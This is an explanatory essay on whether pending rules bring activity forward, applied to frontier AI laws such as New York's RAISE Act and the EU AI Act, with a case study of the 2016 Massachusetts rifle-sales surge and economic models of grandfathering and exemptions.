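# Rushing to beat an AI rule: whether a pending restriction brings training, release and chip buying forward, and how to detect it

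## What does it mean to pull activity forward ahead of a rule?

Governments usually announce a restriction before it takes effect. Until then, the people it will affect can still act under the old rules, and some do sooner what they had planned to do later. For example, assault-rifle sales in Massachusetts surged briefly in July 2016. Economists call this behavior anticipation. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) defines it as people reacting to the possibility of a new policy, so that the policy has an effect before anyone has implemented it. Rules on artificial intelligence now come with start dates too, and the companies that build the most capable models may have the same reason to hurry.

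One of those dates is close, as New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From then on, a developer that makes a new frontier model available to others must publish a transparency report at or before launch. If the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that the model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Suppose a company has a model almost ready in December 2026. If it launches on December 30, it needs no such report until it substantially modifies the model. If it launches two weeks later, it must publish one by launch day. The question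 is whether this difference would make the company launch sooner.

### Announcement, compliance and the time between

The *announcement date* is the day those affected learn of a rule, and the *compliance date* is the day its duties or limits start to apply. The *anticipation window* runs from the first credible sign of the rule to the compliance date. It can open before any formal announcement, since a leak or a draft bill with a good chance of passing may be a credible sign.

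The RAISE Act's compliance date is clear, but its announcement date is harder to identify. The chronology below follows the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The legislature passes the bill |
| December 19, 2025 | The governor signs it |
| January 6, 2026 | Lawmakers introduce an amendment the governor has negotiated |
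| March 27, 2026 | The governor signs the amendment |
| January 1, 2027 | The duties bind |

The window lasts about a year and a half if it opens with the vote in June 2025, but only nine months if it opens with the last signature in March 2026. The amendment also moved the compliance date from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to January 1, 2027. An analyst who starts the window in March 2026 will treat all earlier rushing as normal activity.

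In the European Union, the uncertainty is about which date a company would try to beat. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act gives three dates for providers of general-purpose models. Their duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission began enforcing those duties, with fines if necessary, on August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The compliance date is therefore August 2, 2025, but a company worried only about fines had another year.

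The extra time for older models is an example of *grandfathering*, which means exempting whatever people bought, built or released before a cut-off date, or giving it longer to comply. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) traces the word to laws in the American South that excused men from literacy tests and poll taxes if their grandfathers had voted. Grandfathering can be temporary or open-ended, and the AI Act has both kinds. Under *Article 111*, the Act's transitional clause (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), older general-purpose models get only their two years, while most high-risk AI systems already in service stay outside the Act until someone significantly changes their design. An open-ended exemption is worth more, so it gives a stronger reason to act before the cut-off.

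Lawmakers can try to remove that reason by setting the cut-off in the past, before anyone knew of the rule. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works in the environmental markets they study. Firms there have learned to expect regulation, so it is hard to find a period when nobody suspected a rule was coming. Often, too, no one measured what each firm was doing at the time.

### What a developer could hurry

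Four activities could move: buying chips, training models, releasing them, and using them inside the company.

AI developers need large numbers of specialized chips. These chips and the processing they do are usually called *compute*. A rule that limits who may buy chips gives buyers a reason to buy early. Chips are also the only item of the four that a company can store.

A company building a new model uses its chips mostly for training. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the whole process of repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The total arithmetic in a run is its training compute, which laws measure in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which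 is a number of operations per second. For example, they calculate that an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 530,000 such chips for a week, or about 10,000 for a year, and real runs do not reach a chip's full rated speed.

A FLOP threshold is a set amount of training computation above which a rule applies. New York's is 10^26. In the EU, *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 has "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. Lawmakers favor these thresholds mostly for practical reasons. As Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it before release, and an outsider such as the cloud company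 that supplies the chips can check it. Compute also rises with cost, so small firms fall below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly explains that the threshold makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. It is imperfect because compute is a rough proxy for capability and a rougher one for danger, and because better methods let developers do more with less compute. *Recital 111* of the AI Act accordingly calls for adjusting the threshold over time.

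What counts toward the total affects what a developer can gain by hurrying. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. New York also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model below the threshold today can cross it after further training. New York's definition of a frontier model also doesn't depend on when the training took place. Under the RAISE Act, finishing a run in December 2026 instead of February 2027 therefore gains a developer nothing by itself, and the only deadline worth beating is the one for launch.

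*Release* means making a model available outside the company that developed it. New York's term, "deploy", covers making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The EU's term, "placing on the market", also covers some internal use. According to the European Commission, it includes a company's use of a model in internal processes that are essential to a service it sells or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

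*Internal use* is a developer's own use of a model, including to build the next one, whether or not the public ever gets access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that make them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The RAISE Act regulates internal use lightly, requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a California bill would go much further. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for AI research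 and how soon they may use a new model for that research.

A question about rushing to beat an AI rule should specify which activity the rule covers. A duty that applies to launches gives companies a reason to launch early, but not to order chips early. A limit on internal use could cause a rush that release dates would not show.

### Four patterns that look alike

Suppose a company has been buying 100 chips a month and would have kept doing so without the rule. The estimate of what would have happened without the rule is the *counterfactual*. *Excess* is how far activity rises above the counterfactual before the deadline, and *shortfall* is how far it falls below the counterfactual afterwards. The invented figures below show four things that could happen around a deadline. In the last row, the company's needs are growing, so its counterfactual is the figures in that row instead of 100 a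 month.

| Chips bought per month | 3 months before | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-forward | 100 | 110 | 130 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 600 |
| Last-chance activity | 100 | 110 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 640 |
| Stockpiling | 100 | 110 | 130 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 580 |
| Ordinary growth | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 865 |

The first three columns are identical. Nobody who looked only at purchases before the deadline could say which row they were in.

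*Pull-forward* is activity that happens earlier than it otherwise would have because a rule is coming. For example, a company that planned to buy 600 chips might buy 40 more than planned before the deadline and 40 fewer after it, leaving the total at 600. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) calls this a "pre-buy" when firms do it with equipment, and its model predicts that demand falls afterwards by as much as it rose before.

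*Last-chance activity* would not have happened without the rule, so the 40 extra chips are a net addition and no shortfall follows. Costello and Grainger show how a restriction can increase the activity it restricts. If firms expect a regulator to hand out future pollution rights in proportion to past pollution, each has a reason to pollute more now than it would if no regulation were expected. A developer might likewise release a model it would otherwise have shelved, so that the model is grandfathered. A real rush can include both kinds of activity, which is why Chen, Tebbe and Weber (2026), in *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets*, ask how many early purchases are additional and how many would have happened later anyway.

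*Stockpiling* means buying more than current use requires, to hold a reserve for when buying is restricted. Here the rule allows only 80 chips a month and the company needs 100. Its reserve of 40 covers the gap for two months, and in the third it is 20 chips short. The sign of stockpiling is that the number of new chips the company puts into service each month, which the table doesn't show, stays at 100 while purchases rise. Stockpiling overlaps with the first two patterns because the word describes what a buyer does with the goods, which may be ones it would have bought later anyway or ones it would otherwise never have bought.

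With *ordinary growth* the rule has no effect. The deadline happens to fall in the middle of a climb.

Even the columns after the deadline may not distinguish last-chance buying from pull-forward. Suppose that in the last-chance row the new rule also makes chips less useful, so the company buys 90, 85 and 85 after the deadline. The total is then 600, the same as with pull-forward, although no purchase has changed its date. Only later months would show the difference, because purchases would return to 100 if the company had merely bought early but stay lower if the rule had discouraged it.

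Growth can hide a rush. If the company in the bottom row moves ten chip purchases from the month after the deadline to the month before, it buys 140 chips in each month. Its purchases level off instead of falling, which could happen for many other reasons. AI activity is also growing, so any finding of a rush depends on a statistical estimate of how fast activity would have grown anyway.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, note that when researchers see a change before a policy starts, they usually conclude that the two are linked for some reason other than anticipation, such as lawmakers responding to the trend. Anticipation would produce the same pattern, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations. Legislators write rules for frontier AI partly because it is moving fast, so one would expect fast movement before a rule even if no company were rushing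 to beat it.

### Why a rush would matter, and when it would not

The most direct worry is that companies may cut testing short. A company that moves a launch up by three weeks has to save that time somewhere, and the checks before release are an obvious place. Even if it tests as thoroughly as before, launching before the rule takes effect may let it avoid having to publish the results.

A rush can also leave a larger stock outside the rule. Chen and colleagues argue that because cars last for many years, a burst of buying before a new tax can put dirtier vehicles on the road long after the tax begins. Chips also last for years. Models become outdated faster, so a grandfathered model may have few users left by the time its exemption ends. Openly released models are an exception because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

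Third, pulling purchases forward makes it harder to learn whether the rule works. In the pull-forward row, the company buys about 113 chips a month before the deadline and 87 after it. Someone comparing only those averages would conclude that the rule cut purchases by almost a quarter, although it didn't change the six-month total. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins warn that studies which ignore anticipation are likely to be badly biased for this reason. A common remedy is to drop the data from just before the rule starts, but that works only if the dropped period covers all the early buying. Without the last month before the deadline, the company's earlier average is still 105.

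Much of this rushing would be harmless. If a company launches a well-tested model on December 30 instead of January 13, the public loses at most a report, since the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the RAISE Act's preamble. Acting early can even do some good. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, firms that buy trucks ahead of an emission standard retire their oldest and dirtiest ones sooner, and overall pollution can rise or fall. Releasing an AI model early might also help if it replaces a less secure one.

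A rush is less worrying if a later drop in activity offsets it, as when a quiet January follows a busy December. That is plausible for launches and chips, but less so for training and internal use. Buying a truck early removes the need to buy it later. A company that has a new model early, however, can use it to develop the next one, which may then arrive early too. The drop might then never come, and the weeks gained before the deadline would carry over into the period the rule was meant to govern.

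## What happened to rifle sales in Massachusetts in July 2016?

Gun dealers in Massachusetts must record every sale in a state database, so researchers could track the rifle surge of July 2016 day by day and estimate how much buyers cut back afterwards. Unlike under the New York and EU rules, buyers had almost no notice, because the attorney general announced a new reading of an old ban on the day it took effect. The surge therefore shows how people reacted in the first days of a weakly enforced restriction, but is little guide to how they would spread their purchases over a long anticipation window.

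### An old ban with a new reading

Massachusetts passed its assault weapons ban in 1998 and took the core of its definition from the 1994 federal ban. The law lists weapons by name, including the Colt AR-15 and the AK-47, and also bans "copies or duplicates" of them. A separate test bans semiautomatic rifles, which reload themselves after each shot, if they accept a detachable magazine and have at least two of five features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers left off enough of these features to pass the test and sold the rifles as "Massachusetts compliant". *Enforcing the Massachusetts Assault Weapons Ban*, from the state attorney general's office, estimates that people bought about 10,000 of them in 2015.

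On July 20, 2016, Attorney General Maura Healey declared that such rifles were illegal copies. The *Enforcement Notice* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2016) set out two tests, and meeting either one made a rifle a copy. A rifle meets the similarity test if its internal working parts are substantially similar to those of a listed weapon. It meets the interchangeability test if its receiver (the frame that holds the working parts) accepts two or more key components, such as the trigger assembly or the bolt carrier, that are interchangeable with a listed weapon's. Removing a flash suppressor or fixing a folding stock in place no longer made any difference.

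The legislature had not changed the law, and there had been no public debate to warn buyers. In a letter to dealers dated July 19, Healey (2016) wrote that the notice would take effect the next day. The *Remarks of Attorney General Maura Healey* (2016) quotes her as saying at a press conference on the morning of July 20 that it was "effective immediately". Her office promised not to apply the new reading to weapons obtained before July 20, so existing owners could keep their rifles. Dealers could sell their remaining stock only to buyers in states that allowed it.

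Many buyers and sellers nevertheless behaved as if they had until midnight. The Mass Firearms School, a shop in Holliston, stayed open until 11:59 p.m. and emailed customers that it was their "LAST DAY" to buy a semiautomatic rifle, according to *Massachusetts gun shops redefine business after AG Healey's ban* (2016) on Guns.com. Dealers sold 51 rifles on Monday, 132 on Tuesday and 2,549 on Wednesday, according to state figures in CommonWealth Beacon's *Healey triggers gun buying frenzy* (2016). Healey's office counted 2,251 of the Wednesday rifles as banned.

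According to Healey, these sales were already illegal. But her office soon said it would not pursue individuals who had bought in good faith on July 20, although it still threatened the dealers (CommonWealth Beacon, *Healey backs down on threat*, 2016). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office later extended the promise in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Assault Weapons Ban Enforcement Notice* to owners of weapons obtained "on or before" that date. The announcement and compliance dates were officially the same, but confusion and lenient enforcement gave buyers a few extra hours.

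### Estimating what would have sold anyway

Meenakshi Balakrishna and Kenneth Wilbur, of the University of California San Diego, tried to measure how many of the sales were due to the notice. They released a first draft as *How the Massachusetts Assault Weapons Ban Enforcement Notice Changed Firearm Sales* (2021). The final study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* the following year, and Clark (2022) summarizes it for the university in *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans*.

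The data came from a public records request and covered 954,015 dealer sales between January 2006 and April 2018. Each record gave the date, the dealer, an anonymous buyer number, and the make and model of the gun, but not whether it was an assault weapon. Dealers also entered the names inconsistently, so the rifles alone appeared under 44,710 combinations of make and model.

Balakrishna and Wilbur gave three research assistants the legal definition of an assault weapon and a list of the 98 best-selling rifle entries of 2016. Each assistant looked up the specifications independently. All three agreed that 40 entries were assault weapons and 27 were not, and the other 31 were labeled ambiguous. The researchers then used software to find other spellings of the same names and checked the matches by hand. Of the rifles sold in 2016, 25% counted as assault rifles, 12% as other rifles and 18% as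 ambiguous. The remaining 46% were mostly rarer models that nobody had classified.

The next step was to estimate the counterfactual. For each type of gun, Balakrishna and Wilbur fitted a regression to daily sales up to July 19, 2016. A regression finds the weights that make a set of known quantities best predict another quantity. In simplified form, theirs was:

log(sales on a day) = weighted log(sales on each of the previous 28 days) + calendar effects + weighted log(licenses issued that day and on each of the previous 10 days) + error

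The calendar effects allow for weekdays, holidays, the time of year and the long-run trend. Saturdays are busy, for example, while Sundays and Mondays are slow. The licenses are useful because nobody can legally buy a gun in Massachusetts without one, and a new license often leads to a purchase. A license took about 35 to 40 days to arrive, so anyone who received one in early August 2016 had applied before the notice, and the notice could not have affected the number issued then. This no longer holds once people who applied after July 20 start to receive their licenses, so the researchers stopped their estimate 25 days after the notice.

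To test the model, they refitted it without data from the ten days before the notice, then compared its predictions for those days with actual sales. It underpredicted total gun sales by 13.8%. Its worst errors were on July 10 and 11, when it missed by about half. For assault rifles, its average daily error was 9%. These days were hard to predict because they came soon after mass shootings in Orlando and Dallas. An error of this size would be serious if the notice had raised sales by 20%, but the actual increase was many times larger.

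### The surge and the drop

The table shows how far sales were above or below the prediction, first for July 20 to 24 and then for the following three weeks.

| Type of gun | First five days | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | +1,349 (+560%) | −211 (−58%) |
| Unclassified rifles | +1,001 (+431%) | −231 (−25%) |
| Ambiguous rifles | +178 (+261%) | +127 (+40%) |
| Other rifles | +37 (+87%) | +43 (+21%) |
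| Handguns | +289 (+28%) | −169 (−4%) |
| Shotguns | +106 (+83%) | +13 (+2%) |

Most of the excess came on July 20. It was concentrated in the guns the notice affected, which is good evidence that the notice caused it. Handgun sales rose 28%, and a general panic about guns would have raised them much more. The unclassified rifles probably included many banned ones, since their sales rose and fell in a similar way to those of the banned rifles. This would help explain why Healey's office counted 2,251 banned rifles on July 20 alone, when Balakrishna and Wilbur found 1,349 extra assault rifles over five days.

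Sales of ambiguous rifles stayed high after the surge. That group included the Ruger Mini-14, the Springfield M1A and the Beretta Cx4 Storm, which the notice named as examples of rifles that were not copies. Some buyers may have switched to rifles they knew they could still buy.

Nearly all the buyers had bought a gun before. People making their first recorded purchase since 2006 accounted for only 2.5% of the surge in assault rifle sales. The licensing delay must be part of the reason, because someone without a license on July 20 could not have obtained one in time to buy.

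Judging by the quantities, most buyers seem to have bought for themselves. People who bought a single gun took 59.6% of the rifles sold in the five days, and people who bought two took another 22.1%. Thirty people bought between five and fifteen rifles each and one bought 27, together making up 8.3% of the total. In the five days before the notice, buyers of five or more had taken 3.3%. Balakrishna and Wilbur suggest that some of the bulk buyers hoped to resell at a profit.

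### How much of the surge did buyers pay back?

If the surge had only pulled sales forward, an equal shortfall would have followed. In the three weeks after the surge, the shortfall in assault rifle sales was 211, or 16% of the excess of 1,349. At that rate, cancelling the excess would have taken 1,349 ÷ 211 = 6.4 three-week periods, or about 19 weeks. Before publication, Balakrishna and Wilbur gave the figure as 6.4 weeks, apparently because they forgot to multiply by three.

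Even the 16% depends heavily on the counterfactual. Assault rifle sales in the first five days were 1,349, or 560%, above the model's prediction, which implies a prediction of about 241, or 48 a day. Sales in the next three weeks were 211, or 58%, below the prediction, which implies a prediction of about 364, or only 17 a day. No other type of gun has a predicted fall nearly as steep, and the prediction for unclassified rifles fell only from 46 a day to 44. The model may have predicted that the buying that followed the Orlando shooting would fade, or one of the figures may be wrong. The table below shows how much the choice of counterfactual matters, given that dealers actually sold about 153 assault rifles in those three weeks.

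| Assumption about sales without the notice | Excess | Shortfall in three weeks | Share paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction | 1,349 | 211 | 16% |
| The prediction corrected for its 9% error before the notice | 1,325 | 247 | 19% |
| A steady 48 a day | 1,349 | about 860 | 64% |

The surge is almost the same size in every row because it is so much larger than normal sales. The share offset by below-normal sales afterward ranges from a sixth to nearly two-thirds.

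The August shortfall isn't a clean measure of early buying either. Some people stayed away because they had bought in July, and others because the rifles were now illegal. The study can't separate the two, so it can't show how many of the 1,349 purchases were pull-forward and how many were last-chance purchases. Later sales data don't settle the question, because assault-rifle sales never returned to their old level. They were 66% lower in 2017 than in 2015, and 64% lower in the first half of 2017 than in the first half of 2016. Sales of the other types were similar to earlier years or higher.

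If the notice caused most of that fall, it reduced sales by much more than the surge had added. The 2,251 banned rifles sold on July 20 equal less than three months of sales at the 2015 rate of about 10,000 a year, while a 66% fall lasting a year removes about eight months of sales. Balakrishna and Wilbur don't claim that the notice caused the whole fall, because they had no comparison group for 2017 and a national election had taken place in the meantime.

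### How the results changed before publication

The February 2021 draft gave its results for what it called "tagged" assault rifles. The table compares them with the final ones.

| Assault-rifle sales | February 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | +616% | +560% |
| Next three weeks | −9% | −58% |
| 2017 compared with earlier periods | −28% to −30% | −64% to −66% |

Both versions show an enormous surge, but the draft suggests that the notice had a modest lasting effect, while the final version suggests that it removed about two-thirds of the market. The two versions may have counted different rifles. If the draft included more rifles that remained legal, their continued sales would have made the overall fall look smaller.

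The final classification may also include some legal rifles, so some of the apparently illegal sales in 2017 may have been lawful. The notice listed the IWI Tavor and all .22-caliber rimfire rifles as examples of guns that were not copies. Yet the assistants' list of assault rifles includes the Tavor, with 137 sales in 2016, and the Smith & Wesson M&P 15-22, a .22-caliber rimfire rifle with about 1,000 sales under various spellings. Together they make up almost a fifth of the 6,170 sales on that list. These rifles would have been illegal under the features test only if they had two or more of the banned features.

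Other sales probably did break the law. The Attorney General's Office expected voluntary compliance and published no list of banned models, so dealers had to work out which of their guns met the tests. Balakrishna and Wilbur found no evidence that enforcement increased. Their possible explanations for the continued sales include deliberate defiance and ignorance of the notice, but they call these speculation.

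### Orlando, backdating and missing sales

In June 2016, a gunman in Orlando killed 49 people with an AR-15-style rifle. Over the following week, sales of some of the affected rifles rose by as much as 450% in Massachusetts, according to Healey. Wilbur told Clark that most of the buying after mass shootings is probably due to concern about new restrictions. If so, people began buying in anticipation of a restriction in June, and the July surge was the second rush. The model predicted sales for July 20 from the previous 28 days, which all fell after Orlando, while buying was still high. Its estimate of normal demand would then include part of the first rush, and the total effect of expecting a restriction would be larger than 1,349 rifles.

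Healey said that the Orlando shooting also led her office to review the ban and the state's gun sales, and that the notice came out of this review. High sales thus helped bring about the rule, which is the alternative to anticipation that Malani and Reif describe. This could explain why sales were already high in early July, but not why they jumped from 132 rifles on Tuesday to 2,549 on Wednesday.

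Some sale dates in the database may be wrong, because dealers enter them and Balakrishna and Wilbur know of no state audit. Dealers may have backdated later sales to July 20, because the office had said it would not pursue people who bought in good faith that day. Backdating a sale from July 22 would not affect the results, since both dates are in the five-day period, but backdating one from August would increase both the excess and the shortfall. The researchers found that the database's yearly totals closely matched those from federal background checks, but that comparison can't detect dates that are off by a few weeks.

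Dealers may also have left illegal sales out of the database, in which case sales fell less after July 2016 than the records show. But many dealers evidently saw no need to hide anything. According to Wilbur, buyers and sellers "directly reported their own noncompliance to the state government."

### Conditions that made the surge possible

Several conditions helped rifle sales jump within hours, and an AI rule may or may not share them. All of them were present at once in Massachusetts, so the case can't show which were essential. The stock of rifles limited the surge, so demand was higher than the sales figures show. NECN's *Advocates Rally Against New Mass Gun Law* reports that people in Woburn queued for more than an hour until one shop had no AR-style rifles left.

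| Condition | In Massachusetts | What to ask about an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in stock | Shops had the rifles on their shelves | Does the chip or model already exist, or does someone still have to make it? |
| Fast purchase | A licensed buyer could buy a rifle the same day, but a new license took more than a month | Can a company finish the activity before the deadline, with the permits, power and staff it already has? |
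| Many buyers | Thousands of people each made a small decision | Are there enough companies for a rush to show up in the totals, or only a few whose plans vary anyway? |
| Durable goods | A rifle bought in 2016 would still work many years later | Will a chip or model obtained early still be useful once the rule applies? |
| Safe past purchases | Owners could keep rifles they already had, and the office soon extended this to rifles bought on July 20 | Does the rule exempt what companies bought, trained or released before the cut-off? |

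## When does it pay a firm to act before a deadline?

A rifle buyer in Massachusetts could beat the ban by spending an evening in a queue. Hurrying is harder for a company, which may have to pay overtime, rent extra computing power, or launch a weaker product than it had planned. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the company saves by escaping the rule and how far it has to bring its plans forward.

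### A simple model of timing

Take a launch that a developer has planned for s months after the deadline. Let K be what the developer saves by launching before the deadline instead, and let c(s) be the cost of bringing the launch forward by s months. The developer hurries if

K > c(s)

The cost rises with s, so there is a furthest date, s*, at which hurrying costs exactly as much as it saves. Developers bring forward the launches they had planned for before s* and leave later ones where they are. The number that move is the planned rate of launches added up from the deadline to s*. If the planned rate is a steady r per month, that is

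N = r × s*

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose developers together plan three launches a month, hurrying costs $10 million for each month that a launch moves, and escaping the rule saves $15 million per launch. Moving a launch is then worthwhile if it was planned for less than s* = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 months after the deadline, so 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 launches move. For example, a launch planned for one month after the deadline moves because hurrying it costs $10 million, while one planned for two months after stays because hurrying it would cost $20 million. Developers make 4.5 extra launches just before the deadline, none for the next month and a half, and then three a month again.

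A light duty may have almost no visible effect on timing. If complying meant only writing a report that cost $500,000, s* would be about a day and a half. The saving from acting early would be larger if the report also had to reveal something the developer wanted to keep private.

Each extra month saved probably costs more than the last, since a developer will use the cheapest ways of saving time first. If the cost were $10 million times the square of the months saved, s* would be 1.2 months and 3.7 launches would move. Doubling K would then increase the rush by only about 40%, rather than doubling it as it would with a steady monthly cost. A much stricter rule might therefore cause only a slightly larger rush.

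The simple version also assumes that all 4.5 launches can happen on the last day. Launches need engineers, testers and chips, and developers may have few to spare. If they can manage only e extra launches a month, they must spread the rush over the weeks before the deadline, and each launch has to move further to reach a free slot. After N launches have moved, the next one in line is planned for N/3 months after the deadline, and the nearest free slot is N/e months before it. Developers stop when that distance reaches 1.5 months:

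N/3 + N/e = 1.5

| Extra launches possible per month | Launches that move | Start of the rush | Gap after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.5 | At the deadline | 1.5 months |
| 9 | 3.4 | 0.4 months before | 1.1 months |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.8 months before | 0.8 months |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 months before | 0.4 months |

In the bottom row, launches rise from three a month to four for about five weeks, then stop for eleven days, which would be hard to notice. Short notice reduces the rush further when capacity is tight. If developers had room for three extra launches a month and heard of the rule two weeks ahead, they could fit in only about 1.5 extra launches.

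### What an exemption is worth

K depends heavily on the transition clause, the part of a law that sets how it applies to what already exists. Suppose a model stays in use for 15 months after launch, and complying costs $1 million for each month of use.

| Transition clause | K | Launches that move, with no capacity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption for models launched before the deadline | $15 million | 4.5 |
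| Six-month grace period for those models | $6 million | 1.8 |
| No exemption | $0 | 0 |
| Exemption only for models launched before the announcement | $0 once the rule is public | 0 |

A grace period that outlasts the model is worth as much as a permanent exemption. The EU's AI Act gives older general-purpose models two years, which would cover all 15 months in this example.

Some exemptions end when the owner changes the exempted thing. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, reasons that a factory already closing for renovation can install new safety equipment cheaply, so it needs an exemption less. A developer that expects to modify its model substantially after four months would gain only $4 million from such an exemption, and 1.2 launches would move ahead of the deadline. But owners may avoid useful changes to keep their exemptions. In one of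 Shavell's examples, a factory doesn't build a staff cafeteria because spending that much would end its exemption. A developer might put off improving a model for the same reason.

### Should a law exempt what already exists?

Much of the economic argument against exemptions comes from Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), which treats uncertainty about government action much like any other business uncertainty. His *Transition Policy* (2003) compares exemptions to government cover for flood losses. People who expect that cover build too much on flood plains, and a manufacturer that expects an exemption from any future ban will invest too much in a product that may turn out to be harmful. If it didn't expect an exemption, it would invest less even before lawmakers acted.

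Shavell answers that replacing equipment that already works can be wasteful. Suppose a factory has a safety device that keeps the chance of a $700,000 accident at 7%. A new device would cost $20,000 and lower the chance to 5%.

- Keeping the old device leaves an expected loss of 7% × $700,000 = $49,000.
- Switching costs $20,000 and leaves an expected loss of 5% × $700,000 = $35,000, making $55,000 in all.

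The old factory should keep its device, even if a new factory ought to install the better one, unless an accident would be serious enough. For example, if an accident would cause a $900,000 loss, and a new device costs $22,000 and lowers the chance of an accident to 4%, the expected cost is $63,000 for keeping the old device and $58,000 for switching.

According to Shavell, Kaplow's objection holds where firms must pay for whatever harm they cause, because an exemption would then shield them from costs they ought to consider. Under a regulatory standard, a sensible regulator would exempt a firm only when the cost of making it change exceeded the benefit. But this assumes that the regulator knows those costs. Shavell also accepts that exemptions attract firms into an activity early to qualify, and concludes that exemptions are therefore desirable less often.

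Shavell's case for exemptions covers only precautions that last. It doesn't cover tank inspections, for example, because a firm can change how often it does them at any time, and last year's inspections don't make this year's cheaper. Many duties on AI developers, such as reporting incidents or publishing assessments, are similar, so there is little reason to exempt older models from them. The case for an exemption is stronger when a rule governs how developers train models, because an older model might need expensive retraining to comply.

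Even a justified exemption may need an end date. Shavell criticizes the US Clean Air Act for giving power plants built before 1970 an exemption with no time limit. Old plants become more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improve, so the case for the exemption weakens every year. Yet many of those plants were still running in 2008 and produced most of the air pollution from power generation.

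Kaplow and Shavell also disagree about who should bear the risk of a new law. Kaplow argues that firms can usually insure themselves or spread the risk among many shareholders. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a new law causes losses for many policyholders at once. This lack of insurance is a reason to make new rules milder than they would otherwise be.

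How lawmakers soften a rule affects whether people rush to beat it. Kaplow considers a delay for everyone worse than an exemption for existing investments, partly because new investors can rush to invest before the delay ends. A weaker rule that starts at once is often better than a delay. If each increase in strictness brings less benefit than the one before, a rule at 90% of full strength loses less than 10% of the benefit. An immediate start also leaves no waiting period in which to act. But if lawmakers plan to strengthen the rule later, they create another deadline.

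### Moving the cut-off back

A cut-off on the day a rule is announced removes the incentive to hurry, and governments do use early cut-offs. Shavell notes that a Massachusetts zoning law exempts buildings and permits from a new rule only if they predate the first published notice of a public hearing on it. According to Tax Notes, the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended a tax credit for investment in property that businesses put into service after December 31, 1985, a date that had passed before the Act became law.

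The objection is that people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, defends this older view against economists who see little difference between changing the law for past conduct and changing the future consequences of that conduct. Governments may also need people to trust their promises. Logue (1996), in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, argues for guaranteed exemptions when a government withdraws a subsidy it used to encourage an investment. A developer may also need months of notice to hire staff and set up tests.

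But lawmakers can give notice without exempting everyone who acts during the notice period. A law announced in January could take effect in December and exempt only models launched before January. A developer that launched in June would have until December to comply but would gain no exemption by hurrying. If a duty would normally apply only on launch day, such as filing a report, the law could require that report by December for every model launched since January.

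Purchases are harder to undo, because buyers would have to return the goods. A government can instead give less notice, as the United States did in 2023 when it cancelled a 30-day window before new limits on chip exports took effect.

Backdating also works less well once firms expect it, as Costello and Grainger warned. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, adds that firms may lobby for a formula that gives them a larger share of fishing or pollution rights. Nash concludes that governments would have to keep changing the formula unpredictably.

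When permits are based on past pollution, firms can earn more of them by polluting more, which the economist Corbett Grainger calls a "race to allocations" in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023). Governments do not always try to prevent this. According to Costello and Grainger, the EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the free permits for 2005 on emissions from 2001 to 2004. They propose the opposite formula, which gives more rights to firms that used less. In their simulation of nearly 5,000 fishing firms, the usual formula reduced fish stocks below the level expected with no regulation, while the reversed one let stocks begin to recover before the market opened. An AI law could similarly discourage rushing by giving developers that complied early an advantage, such as a faster review.

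### When the rule may change

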